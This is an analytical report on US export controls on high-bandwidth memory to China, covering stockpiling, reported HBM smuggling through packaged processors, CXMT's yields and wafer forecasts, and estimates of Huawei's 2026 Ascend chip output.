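BIS also restricted more manufacturing equipment in the same rule, because blocking HBM sales to China would have little lasting effect if Chinese companies could buy everything they needed to make it. BIS's *Revisions/Additions to: Advanced Computing & SME Rule* (2024), a slide presentation for exporters, describes new controls on 24 types of tools.

Two of the controls concern through-silicon vias, the vertical wires in a stack. One covers machines that etch the holes for them. A machine needs a licence if it can do all of the following:

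- etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide
- remove more than 7 micrometres of silicon per minute
- keep the variation in depth across the wafer to 2 percent or less

The other control covers machines that remove silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the ends of the vias and that stop at a precise depth. BIS included speed and uniformity because a factory needs both to produce large volumes with few defects. The control does not cover slower or less uniform machines for older types of packaging.

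These licence requirements apply to the whole of China. BIS set narrower requirements for equipment that older factories also use, such as the machinery that etches the deep, narrow capacitors in which DRAM stores data. Suppliers need a licence to sell this machinery to 16 organisations that BIS specially marked on the Entity List, or to a Chinese factory that they know is making advanced chips.

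BIS also changed its definition of an advanced DRAM chip, which it uses to decide which memory factories count as advanced. The old definition used the width of the chip's smallest features, with a limit of 18 nanometres. A factory could store more data in the same area by stacking dies without meeting that definition. The December 2024 definition covers DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. An 8 GB stack of HBM2 holds 64 gigabits on about 92 square millimetres, or about 0.7 gigabits per square millimetre, so a factory making it would count as advanced.

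However, a note to the definition mistakenly tells exporters to measure capacity in gigabytes, which would give the same stack a density of only 0.09. BIS writes that it changed the definition partly to include HBM, so gigabits must be the intended unit. In January 2025, the agency broadened the definition further and added a test based on the number of through-silicon vias in each die.

BIS wrote a new foreign direct product rule for tools that need a licence throughout China. The rule can apply to a machine made abroad if it contains even one chip made with US technology. CSIS thinks this could conceivably cover all the chipmaking equipment in the world. BIS exempted exports from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and most of the European Union, and from any other country that adopts equivalent controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not among the 33.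 Officials told CSIS that the exemption gives South Korea a reason to adopt similar controls.

A Dutch or Japanese company can therefore export from home under its own government's rules, but needs a US licence to ship the same machine from a factory in Malaysia. AI Frontiers describes this as a serious gap, because Japan and the Netherlands still allow sales of older immersion lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. Chinese companies can expose each layer several times on these machines to make finer patterns than one pass allows, although this is slower and causes more defects. The commentary also criticises the lack of controls on equipment for hybrid bonding, which makes stacks thinner by joining dies directly, without solder bumps. This omission matters most for future generations of HBM.

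### The legal position of CXMT

BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List alongside the HBM rule, but CXMT was not one of them. AI Frontiers attributes CXMT's omission to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, an equipment maker that earns 45 percent of its revenue in China. In May 2025, BIS was reportedly considering adding CXMT, but by February 2026 the plan appeared to have been shelved for diplomatic reasons.

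CXMT still faces the restrictions that apply to any Chinese memory maker. Its suppliers need licences for the via-etching machines and for equipment going to a factory that they know produces advanced DRAM. But they can sell it less sensitive equipment for its other factories without a licence, which they could not do if it were on the Entity List.

AI Frontiers recommends listing CXMT, which would put much more pressure on CXMT's American suppliers than on its Japanese ones. Even if BIS gave CXMT the special marking that extends US controls to foreign-made tools, the exemption for allies would generally let Tokyo Electron keep shipping from Japan. The Japanese government would have to stop those sales itself, and AI Frontiers notes that Japan lacks the sweeping powers the United States has to restrict exports to particular companies.

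CXMT is on a different US list, which the Pentagon keeps under Section 1260H of a defence law for companies it considers linked to China's military. The designation restricts business with the Pentagon but does not require anyone to get an export licence. TechSpot's *Chip manufacturer CXMT asks Pentagon to remove it from list* (2026) reports that the Pentagon confirmed the designation. CXMT then sued in a Washington federal court on 28 August 2026 to have it removed. A compliance lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) expects the case to test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to justify the designation.

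CXMT had commercial reasons to sue. It hoped to use a global memory shortage to expand abroad, Wang (2026) reports in *CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*. Winning would not give it access to more equipment. By November it also faced political opposition in the United States, where Senator Tom Cotton called for CXMT to be shut out of the US market, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT*.

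## How stockpiles and smuggling kept foreign memory flowing to China

Before exporters needed a licence to sell HBM to China, Chinese companies had bought enough for more than a million AI chips. After the rule took effect, some memory still reached China attached to unwanted processors. Estimates of the smuggling are closer to guesses than those of the stockpile, which are fairly specific but seem to come from a single research firm.

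### Buying before the deadline

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks directly to China. About 7 million of them went in the four weeks between the rule's announcement and the compliance deadline at the end of December 2024. The study's estimated total, including other suppliers and indirect routes, is 13 million.

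AI Frontiers also gives a total of 13 million stacks but attributes all of them to Samsung, with 6 million sold before the announcement and 7 million after. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Samsung directly sold only 4.4 million before the announcement. The 1.6 million difference equals the amount SemiAnalysis attributes to other suppliers and routes, so AI Frontiers probably included that amount in Samsung's total.

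Epoch AI also starts from 13 million. All three figures look like the same estimate repeated, so their agreement is weak confirmation. A teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C found Samsung or SK Hynix memory, which confirms where the memory came from but not how much there was.

It is also unclear whether the 13 million stacks include any that arrived after the deadline. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an earlier SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), describes 13 million stacks bought before the ban and treats later deliveries as extra. The September 2025 study gives the same total but includes "other providers and methods of shipment", which could cover some of those later deliveries.

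Samsung had plenty of HBM to sell because it had won little business from Western AI chipmakers, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese buyers also had ample warning, as the US government signalled for nine months that controls were coming, according to AI Frontiers. AI Frontiers values the final 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion, or over $140 each.

### From stacks to chips

An Ascend 910C carries eight 16 GB stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, the figure that both SemiAnalysis and AI Frontiers use. That total is right only if Huawei received every stack and every finished chip worked.

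Epoch AI drops both assumptions. It gives Huawei 80 percent of the stockpile and supposes that one package in five fails and takes its memory with it, so that Huawei uses up ten stacks for every working 910C. It then subtracts what Huawei had already used in late 2024 and 2025. In stacks, the calculation runs as follows:

| Step | Millions of 16 GB stacks |
|---|---|
| Total stockpile | 13.0 |
| Huawei's 80 percent share | 10.4 |
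| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each | −1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, with eight stacks each | −6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

At ten stacks per working chip, the remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, which together would have about as much memory bandwidth as 270,000 H100s.

That remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it changes a lot when the assumptions do. Huawei would have had enough left for 410,000 chips if 90 percent of packages worked, but only 150,000 if 70 percent did, the rate AI Frontiers uses in a separate calculation. The remainder depends just as much on Huawei's share of the stockpile, which nobody outside the companies seems to know.

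Epoch AI adds memory that it thinks smugglers brought into China during 2025. This raises its estimate of how many 910Cs Huawei could still make in 2026 from 280,000 to 430,000, because Huawei could have used the smuggled memory in 2025's 910Cs and saved part of its stockpile. If the 13 million already includes some smuggled memory, Epoch AI has counted that memory twice.

The old stock is of limited use in newer products. Most of it is eight-layer HBM2E, which suits the 910C but is too slow and holds too little data for the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei designed for decode.

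Patel and colleagues expected China to run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, writing a year later, expects Huawei to use up the stockpile during 2026. Either way, Huawei would enter 2027 relying on Chinese factories and smugglers. China's government appears to have seen the shortage coming. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, but did not ask for better access to lithography machines or to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors.

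### Memory attached to simple processors

In April 2025 Patel and colleagues alleged that two Taiwanese companies were using the rule's exclusion for packaged memory to supply China. They said CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, sent HBM2E to the chip design company Faraday Technology. Faraday reportedly had a packaging firm attach the memory to a cheap logic die, then shipped the result to China, where buyers could remove the memory and use it in AI chips. The main evidence, a sharp rise in CoAsia's revenue just after the controls took effect, was circumstantial.

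Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei, according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that "it is impossible to recover an HBM unit through desoldering."

SemiAnalysis says it raised the matter privately in late January 2025, before publishing. By September, the two companies' revenues had returned to normal, so Patel and colleagues believed the trade through those companies had stopped. They said other smuggling might be continuing.

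It is not clear that these shipments were illegal, as the word "smuggling" implies. The April 2025 report called them "technically allowed", and Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* describes similar packages as legal exports. TechRadar disagrees, because the exclusion requires processing to be the package's dominant function, which is hard to argue when the buyer throws the processor away. TechRadar's reading fits the wording of the exclusion better. But to a customs officer, the package looks like any other AI chip, a processor with memory beside it, and BIS would have to show what the processor was for to prove a violation.

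### Estimating smuggled memory from company accounts

Nobody has published a count of smuggled stacks. Epoch AI infers the volume from the monthly revenue that CoAsia and Faraday report as listed companies, in four steps:

1. Take each company's normal revenue as a baseline and treat anything above it as income from smuggled HBM.
2. Divide that income by an assumed price of $15 per GB.
3. Assign 80 percent of the memory to Huawei, in line with its share of China's AI chip production.
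4. Convert the memory into whichever Ascend chips could use it.

The result is enough memory for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and 80,000 of the 96 GB version of the 950DT in 2026. If a fifth of the packages fail, as before, the 2025 figure corresponds to about 30 million GB of smuggled memory and $450 million of excess revenue, and the 2026 figure to 12 million GB and $180 million.

Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative" and asks readers to treat it as a scenario. It could be too high for two reasons. A memory distributor's revenue rises with memory prices as well as sales volume, and AI Frontiers reports that DRAM prices rose by an estimated 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025. Also, if CoAsia sold to Faraday, the same memory could appear in both companies' accounts. The estimate could instead be too low, because it leaves out any memory smuggled through other companies.

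The estimate also fits poorly with SemiAnalysis's account. Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, while SemiAnalysis described HBM2E. The difference hardly matters for 2025, because the 910C can use HBM2E, but it matters a great deal for 2026 because the 950DT can't. A continuing flow in 2026 is hard to reconcile with revenues that had returned to normal by September 2025, unless they rose again or the trade moved elsewhere.

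### The reports of November 2026

In early November 2026, The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* described a method similar to the one SemiAnalysis had reported. One smuggler owns a chip design firm whose processors give it a reason to order HBM, although they are too weak for any data centre to want. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia join the memory to the processors. The packages are shipped to Hong Kong as processors and then into mainland China, where workshops recover the memory. Stan (2026) recounts in *HBM smuggling* that many stacks crack or warp in the process. If the report is right, Faraday's president was wrong to call recovery impossible, but the report gives no evidence about whether Faraday took part.

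A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of HBM3E now sells for about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. 한 (2026) calculates in *삼성·SK HBM, 중국서 4000달러에 거래"…미국 수출통제 뚫은 밀수 시장* that the memory for a typical AI chip, which needs six to eight stacks, would cost $24,000 to $32,000. The 950DT needs only four stacks, but at $4,000 each they would cost $16,000, or 80% of Epoch AI's $20,000 guess at the chip's sale price.

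Most of the buyers are reportedly Huawei's customers. Huawei has told some of them that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

As TechRadar points out, The Information's report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, seizures or failure rates. The Information also says the full extent of the trade is unclear. The report is therefore decent evidence that packaged memory was still reaching China after SemiAnalysis thought one route had closed, but it gives almost no evidence of how much was arriving.

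The price is more informative. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026), a summary of Taiwanese reporting, had already described Chinese chip companies paying several times the international price for HBM on grey markets. Part of the increase since 2025 must come from the worldwide memory shortage. But Chinese buyers would not pay several times what foreign competitors pay if smugglers could bring in as much as China wanted. The control seems to be making memory scarce and expensive without cutting off the supply, and higher prices make smuggling more profitable.

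The price also matters for Epoch AI's method. A 24 GB stack at $15 per GB would cost $360, which fits the "several hundred dollars" of a year earlier. At $4,000, the same stack costs $167 per GB. Some of that is the smugglers' margin, but if distributors' prices rose even part of the way to that level, a given revenue in 2026 would represent much less memory than Epoch AI assumes.

### Enforcement and its costs

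US prosecutors have pursued chip smugglers, with less visible attention to memory. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said jointly on 16 November that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations involving semiconductors worth billions of dollars, and that fines in export cases had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. Their statement concerned Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for possible export violations involving Nvidia chips, and did not mention HBM.

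In 2024 investigators traced chips inside a Huawei product to TSMC, and the United States then ordered TSMC to stop sending AI chips to China. The Information suggests that Samsung and SK Hynix could face similar scrutiny if their memory keeps turning up in Chinese AI chips, even if they never sold it to China.

BIS has also tightened its checks on chip designers and packaging firms. Until November 2026, a chip could often avoid a licence requirement if an approved packaging company confirmed that it was below the controlled thresholds. The rule that restricted rented computing power also narrowed this fast track, to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies abroad, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. That should make it harder to obtain chips through an obscure design firm and a cooperative packager. But BIS wrote the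 change with processors in mind, and it does not alter the exclusion for packaged memory.

The rule burdens many companies that have nothing to do with smuggling. Samsung and TSMC paused some shipments to Chinese customers while they applied for licences (박, 2026, *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*). The rule covers designs for the 16 and 14 nanometre processes, which are about a decade old, so it also threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars, according to *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026). Stricter checks could raise compliance costs and slow deliveries for Samsung and SK Hynix (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for South Korean chipmakers*).

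AI Frontiers proposes measures aimed more directly at memory. BIS could send chipmakers and packaging firms "red flag" warnings to watch for orders in which the HBM would be easy to remove. It could also investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies knowingly took part. The warnings would take little effort, but the investigations could strain relations with Taiwan and South Korea, the governments whose help BIS most needs.

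Congress could get better information about smuggling by passing the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers from the fines their reports bring in. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the bill in April 2025. AI Frontiers also supports the President's request to raise the BIS budget by 60 percent, to $303 million. The increase of about $114 million is a quarter of the smuggling revenue that Epoch AI's estimate implies for 2025.

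A more direct fix would be to require a licence for any package whose memory exceeds a set bandwidth, however weak its processor. BIS did something like this in its notices of April 2025, and two stacks of HBM3E can exceed the DRAM limit it set. A general rule would also cover legitimate products that use HBM, such as some chips for network equipment, so their makers would have to apply for licences.

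The most damaging gap was the four weeks' notice. If the rule had taken effect the day BIS announced it, China would have had about 6 million stacks instead of 13 million. Huawei's 80 percent would have been 4.8 million. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei used 7.6 million by the end of 2025, so it would have run out during that year. AI Frontiers concludes that future controls should come with as little warning as possible, even before allies have fully agreed. For memory, this involves a trade-off, because BIS depends heavily on South Korean cooperation.

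Trade diplomacy, by contrast, has loosened controls. In November 2025 BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to listed firms' majority-owned subsidiaries, and it has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). The suspension matters more for the equipment that Chinese memory makers need to produce their own HBM than for HBM stacks themselves, because the licence requirement for stacks already covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

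## How much high-bandwidth memory China can make

As the foreign stockpile runs out, the number of AI chips China can build depends more and more on its own memory factories. Those factories have plenty of general capacity. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, should be able to process about 350,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into dies) a month by the end of 2026, not far behind Micron, according to SemiAnalysis's *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026). But CXMT uses nearly all its wafers for ordinary DRAM, and most of the HBM it makes doesn't work.

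### From wafer to working stack

Manufacturers lose some high-bandwidth memory at each of three stages. The memory maker tests the several hundred dies on each wafer, and some fail. It stacks the good ones, and some stacks crack, warp or fail to connect. A packaging company then mounts the finished stacks beside a logic die, and some of those packages fail. The share that survives a stage is that stage's yield.

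Wang and colleagues model CXMT's eight-layer HBM3 with a die yield of about 35 percent and a stacking yield of about 70 percent. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 520 dies of 121 square millimetres, the typical area of an HBM3 stack. If one package in five fails, as Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's Ascend 910C, a wafer gives roughly the following:

| Stage | Share that survives | What is left |
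|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafer | | 520 dies |
| Testing | 35% | 182 dies |
| Stacking in groups of eight | 70% | 16 stacks |
| Packaging with a logic die | 80% | 13 stacks in working chips |

With no losses, the same wafer would give 65 stacks. The yields multiply because each stage starts with only what survived the previous one. Late failures also waste the most, since a bad bond can ruin eight good dies, and a failed 910C package wastes eight good stacks and the processor.

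CXMT loses far more at the testing stage than at the stacking stage, according to figures from Wang and colleagues, although they call stacking its main obstacle. Perfect stacking would raise the combined yield of the first two stages from about 25 to 35 percent. A die yield of 85 percent, the low end of what they consider normal for a mature process of this generation, would raise it to 60 percent. HBM dies are harder to make than ordinary DRAM dies because they are larger and their memory cells have to perform better.

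Taller stacks have lower yields. If layers fail independently, a 70 percent yield for eight-layer stacks means that about 95.6 percent of individual layers succeed. At that rate, only 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work, and each would use 50 percent more dies. CXMT would get about nine stacks from a wafer instead of 16, although each would hold 50 percent more data.

### CXMT's progress

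CXMT began in 2016 as a project backed by the city government of Hefei. It licensed DRAM patents that had belonged to Qimonda, a bankrupt German manufacturer, and hired engineers who had worked at foreign companies. By the second quarter of 2026 it had 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue, which made it the fourth-largest supplier.

CXMT's HBM is much less advanced. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably and having more trouble with the twelve-layer version. They saw a growing chance that it would skip HBM3 and focus on HBM3E, because its customers wanted more competitive memory for 2027.

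CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities by the end of August, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Beijing chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory with their processors. If the tests went well, the two companies could use it in products as early as 2027, when CXMT planned to expand production. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes the current manufacturing as "risk production", which means manufacturing before the process is fully proven. The final product could therefore have different specifications from the samples.

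On 28 October, Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gave the first figures. Its two anonymous sources put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of them said CXMT expected to start limited production within two months. This is consistent with the August report if the earlier output was trial runs and samples.

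Reuters defines yield as the share of chips from a production line that meet specifications, which could refer to dies or finished stacks. It probably refers to stacks, because the range is close to Wang and colleagues' 25 percent for finished HBM3 stacks. If it refers to dies, CXMT's yield of finished stacks would be even lower, because stacking causes further losses. At 70 percent, SK Hynix would get about 45 stacks from the wafer in the table above, nearly three times as many as CXMT.

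CXMT's HBM3E also performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3 in testing, one of the sources told Reuters. The industry's maximum for HBM3 is about 820 GB per second per stack, a third less than for HBM3E. CXMT has sent customers a standard version and another with changes to improve the yield. Its memory will probably cost more than comparable foreign products. Samsung was already selling HBM4 and sending out samples of HBM4E by July.

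Starting production with yields this low makes sense only because Chinese chip designers are so short of memory. Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent in September as memory costs rose. Popa (2026) also reports in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supplies tightened. Downing (2026) reports in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by 25 November.

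### How many wafers will go to HBM

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to increase its HBM production quickly. These are their estimates for the end of each year:

| End of | CXMT wafers per month, all DRAM | For HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

By 2028 CXMT would have 12 percent of the world's HBM wafers, up from 1 percent in 2025. Its share of finished memory would be smaller unless its yields caught up with those of other makers. Yield matters about as much as the number of wafers. At CXMT's modelled yields, 30,000 wafers a month would give about 480,000 stacks before packaging. At SK Hynix's reported yield, they would give almost 1.4 million, about as many as CXMT would get from 85,000 wafers.

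The forecast depends partly on Wang and colleagues' guess that the Chinese government will press CXMT to make more HBM. During the global memory shortage, CXMT has earned more from ordinary DRAM than it could from HBM, and it gets more than three times as many usable bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Its operating margin was about 70 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The prospectus for its stock market listing sets out 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) of spending on production lines and research, and does not mention HBM. The guess still seems reasonable, given how much Beijing wants its own AI chips and how much of CXMT belongs to state investors.

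CXMT also needs tools to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that it had not yet installed them. They thought conversion was inevitable but that well-targeted export controls could slow it greatly. CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected to be added to the US Entity List, though it ultimately was not.

US restrictions leave China several ways to make HBM. According to Epoch AI, they cover Lam Research's via-etching machines but not Tokyo Electron's. They also cover the machines that fill the vias with metal. Wafer-thinning machines face only limited restrictions, and machines for cutting and bonding wafers face none under the US rules. The advanced bonding machines for HBM3 from the South Korean company Hanmi are an exception, according to Patel and colleagues, but CXMT can run older ones more slowly without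 adding much to its costs. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity for via-making and stacking, so controls aimed at CXMT alone would miss part of the supply chain.

CXMT's harder equipment problem is making the dies. Its next DRAM process can in theory work without extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which China cannot buy, and Micron made a comparable generation without them. Wang and colleagues still expect that process to have lower yields and be harder to bring into production, especially for HBM dies. CXMT could compensate for poor yields by processing more wafers, but it would have to divert them from ordinary DRAM or build more factory space.

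Epoch AI uses the wafer forecasts to estimate Huawei's chip output. It assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's annual output would then rise from the equivalent of 0.3 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million in 2028, measured by memory bandwidth. Output would be lower if Huawei ran short of something else first, such as packaging capacity or logic dies. Huawei plans to give the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, 14.4 TB per second of memory bandwidth, more than three times as much as the 950DT. Epoch AI infers that Huawei expects its suppliers to have memory somewhere between HBM3E and HBM4 by then.

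### XMC and Huawei's own brand

XMC, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, is the only other domestic HBM supplier in Epoch AI's estimates. Very little is public about its output, so Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. XMC would then supply about an eighth of Huawei's Chinese-made HBM. Even a serious error in this assumption would change the total only modestly.

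Huawei sells the memory in the 950DT under its own brand name, HiZQ 2.0. The company has not said who makes the memory, and Downing describes Huawei as shipping HBM "without a named source". Epoch AI assumes that CXMT and XMC supply most of it. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to develop custom HBM that does not follow industry standards, and think this will close the bandwidth gap.

A custom design would help explain the 950DT's specifications. The chip has four stacks and 4 TB per second of bandwidth, so each stack has to supply 1 TB per second. If CXMT's standard HBM3E ran at the maximum speed of HBM3, four stacks would supply only 3.3 TB per second. Huawei may be using a wider connection, selecting CXMT's fastest stacks, or relying on foreign memory for more of these chips than Epoch AI thinks, but there isn't enough public information to tell which.

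Huawei lists the 950DT with either 144 GB or 96 GB of memory, at the same bandwidth. These capacities match four HBM3E stacks made from 24-gigabit dies, which hold 36 GB each with twelve layers and 24 GB each with eight. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs of 2026 are the 96 GB version because CXMT is more likely to manage eight layers than twelve. The 96 GB version is probably not a 144 GB chip with one broken stack, since that would have 108 GB and less bandwidth.

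Huawei is developing a more advanced HBM design, with twice the data-pin density of the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix currently mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* reports that Huawei will present the design at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference in February 2027, where CXMT will also present research. The stack has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, and five layers joined by hybrid bonding, according to Peddie's *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (2026).

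Doubling the number of connections lets each one run at half the speed for the same total bandwidth. With 4,096 connections at 4 gigabits per second each, a stack would match the 2,048 GB per second of HBM4. This design suits a company whose suppliers make slower memory dies. China can also buy the machines for bonding wafers, since US rules don't restrict them, and the Chinese company YMTC already uses hybrid bonding to make flash memory.

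The drawback is lower yield, because Huawei's design bonds whole wafers together before cutting them up. A manufacturer that stacks separate dies can test them first and discard the bad ones, but bonding whole wafers puts good dies on top of bad ones. If 90 percent of the dies in each of five layers worked, 59 percent of the stacks would be good. At the 35 percent yield that Wang and colleagues model for CXMT's HBM3 dies, about one stack in 200 would be good. Spare memory cells could rescue some of the bad stacks, but the design needs a much more mature process than CXMT seemed to have in 2026.

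Huawei can probably design such memory, judging by the conference paper, but the paper is very weak evidence that anyone can mass-produce it. Peddie reports that in early December Huawei was still asking prospective Ascend 960DT customers to supply their own HBM, which it would have no reason to do if it had a secure supply.

### Huawei's chips of 2026 by memory source

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 800,000 in 2025. It reaches that total by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The last column converts them into the number of H100s with the same total memory bandwidth:

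| Memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100s with the same bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory | 950PR | 750,000 | 360,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 410,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 290,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 100,000 |

Half of the chips in the table are Huawei's 950PR, which has no HBM. Epoch AI thinks it uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones. A purported photograph of the chip shows its memory too far from the processor to be HBM, and Huawei was mass-producing the chip in early 2026, when CXMT was making a lot of LPDDR and hardly any HBM. The 950PR provides less than a third of the total bandwidth. Chips with Chinese HBM make up 16 percent of the total and provide a quarter of the bandwidth.

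The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but the report doesn't support the breakdown. The 750,000 figure comes from press reports of Huawei's plans, and the two figures that include smuggled memory are as uncertain as the amount smuggled.

The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM follows fairly directly from the wafer forecast. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, and that it takes five months to go from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. These assumptions cut the year's output to the equivalent of about 90,000 wafers, a quarter of what CXMT would produce at 30,000 a month all year. At 16 stacks per wafer, that is 1.4 million stacks. Huawei's share, including XMC's output, would be about 1.2 million. If a fifth of packages failed, almost a million of those stacks would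 end up in working chips, enough for about 245,000 950DTs at four stacks each.

This calculation takes both its wafer and yield figures from SemiAnalysis, so the close match shows only that Epoch AI's result is consistent with those figures. CXMT's real yield for this chip could well be lower. The 950DT needs 24 GB stacks, which CXMT's older process could probably make only with larger dies, and larger dies mean fewer per wafer.

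The timing is harder to explain. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, and at the end of October CXMT was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E. With a five-month lag, wafers that CXMT started in November would become finished chips in April 2027. For 240,000 chips with Chinese memory to exist by the end of December, CXMT and XMC would have had to start the wafers for nearly a million usable stacks by July, when SemiAnalysis thought CXMT could not yet produce even HBM3 reliably. Trial production or an undisclosed custom product might account for some of those stacks, but the estimate still looks too high, and part of that output more likely belongs in 2027.

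### The forecast of a fall in output

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei's output of Ascend chips would fall sharply from an expected 805,000 in 2025. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips, assuming no smuggling. They thought Chinese factories could by then make enough logic dies for more than 5 million 910C chips if the memory were available.

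Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips is at least five times the forecast. Smuggling explains little of the difference. Without the 80,000 chips that use newly smuggled memory and the 150,000 that Huawei could make because earlier smuggling had preserved its stockpile, the total would still be 1.27 million.

Patel and colleagues were wrong mainly about two things. They expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI thinks enough was left for 280,000 more 910Cs. They also considered LPDDR unsuitable for serving leading models at scale, so they did not anticipate a chip like Huawei's 950PR, which is built for the stage of inference that needs the least bandwidth.

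Patel and colleagues' forecast of Chinese HBM has held up much better. Epoch AI's figures imply that CXMT and XMC together would make around 1.5 million stacks for all their customers in 2026, before packaging losses. That is a quarter fewer than the forecast, but the stacks are larger, so the total memory is similar. Given the reports from October and November, both figures may prove too high.

The prediction of a decline also looks more accurate if one counts only chips with HBM. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 production of these chips at 750,000, slightly below the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis gives for 2025. If the Chinese HBM arrived too late for Huawei to make any 950DTs in 2026, the figure would be 510,000. Total memory bandwidth still rises by about two-thirds from 2025 to 2026 in the main estimate, mostly because of the 950PR.

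With the same yields and a five-month lag, SemiAnalysis's wafer forecast implies that CXMT would make about 6 million HBM stacks in 2027, more than four times as many as in 2026.

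## How models can be served with less high-bandwidth memory

Even if CXMT makes 6 million stacks in 2027, Chinese companies will have less HBM than they want, so their deployment capacity also depends on how much work they get from each stack. They can move part of the work to chips with other kinds of memory, and they can change the model and its software so that decode stores and reads fewer bytes.

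### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Both versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 use the same logic dies. The 950PR, for prefill, has 128 GB of slower memory at 1.6 TB per second, and the 950DT, for decode, has up to 144 GB of HBM at 4 TB per second. Epoch AI infers that Huawei split the product to save its scarce HBM for decode. Huawei also shrank the logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to about 400. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, which matters more now that Huawei relies on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC instead of TSMC.

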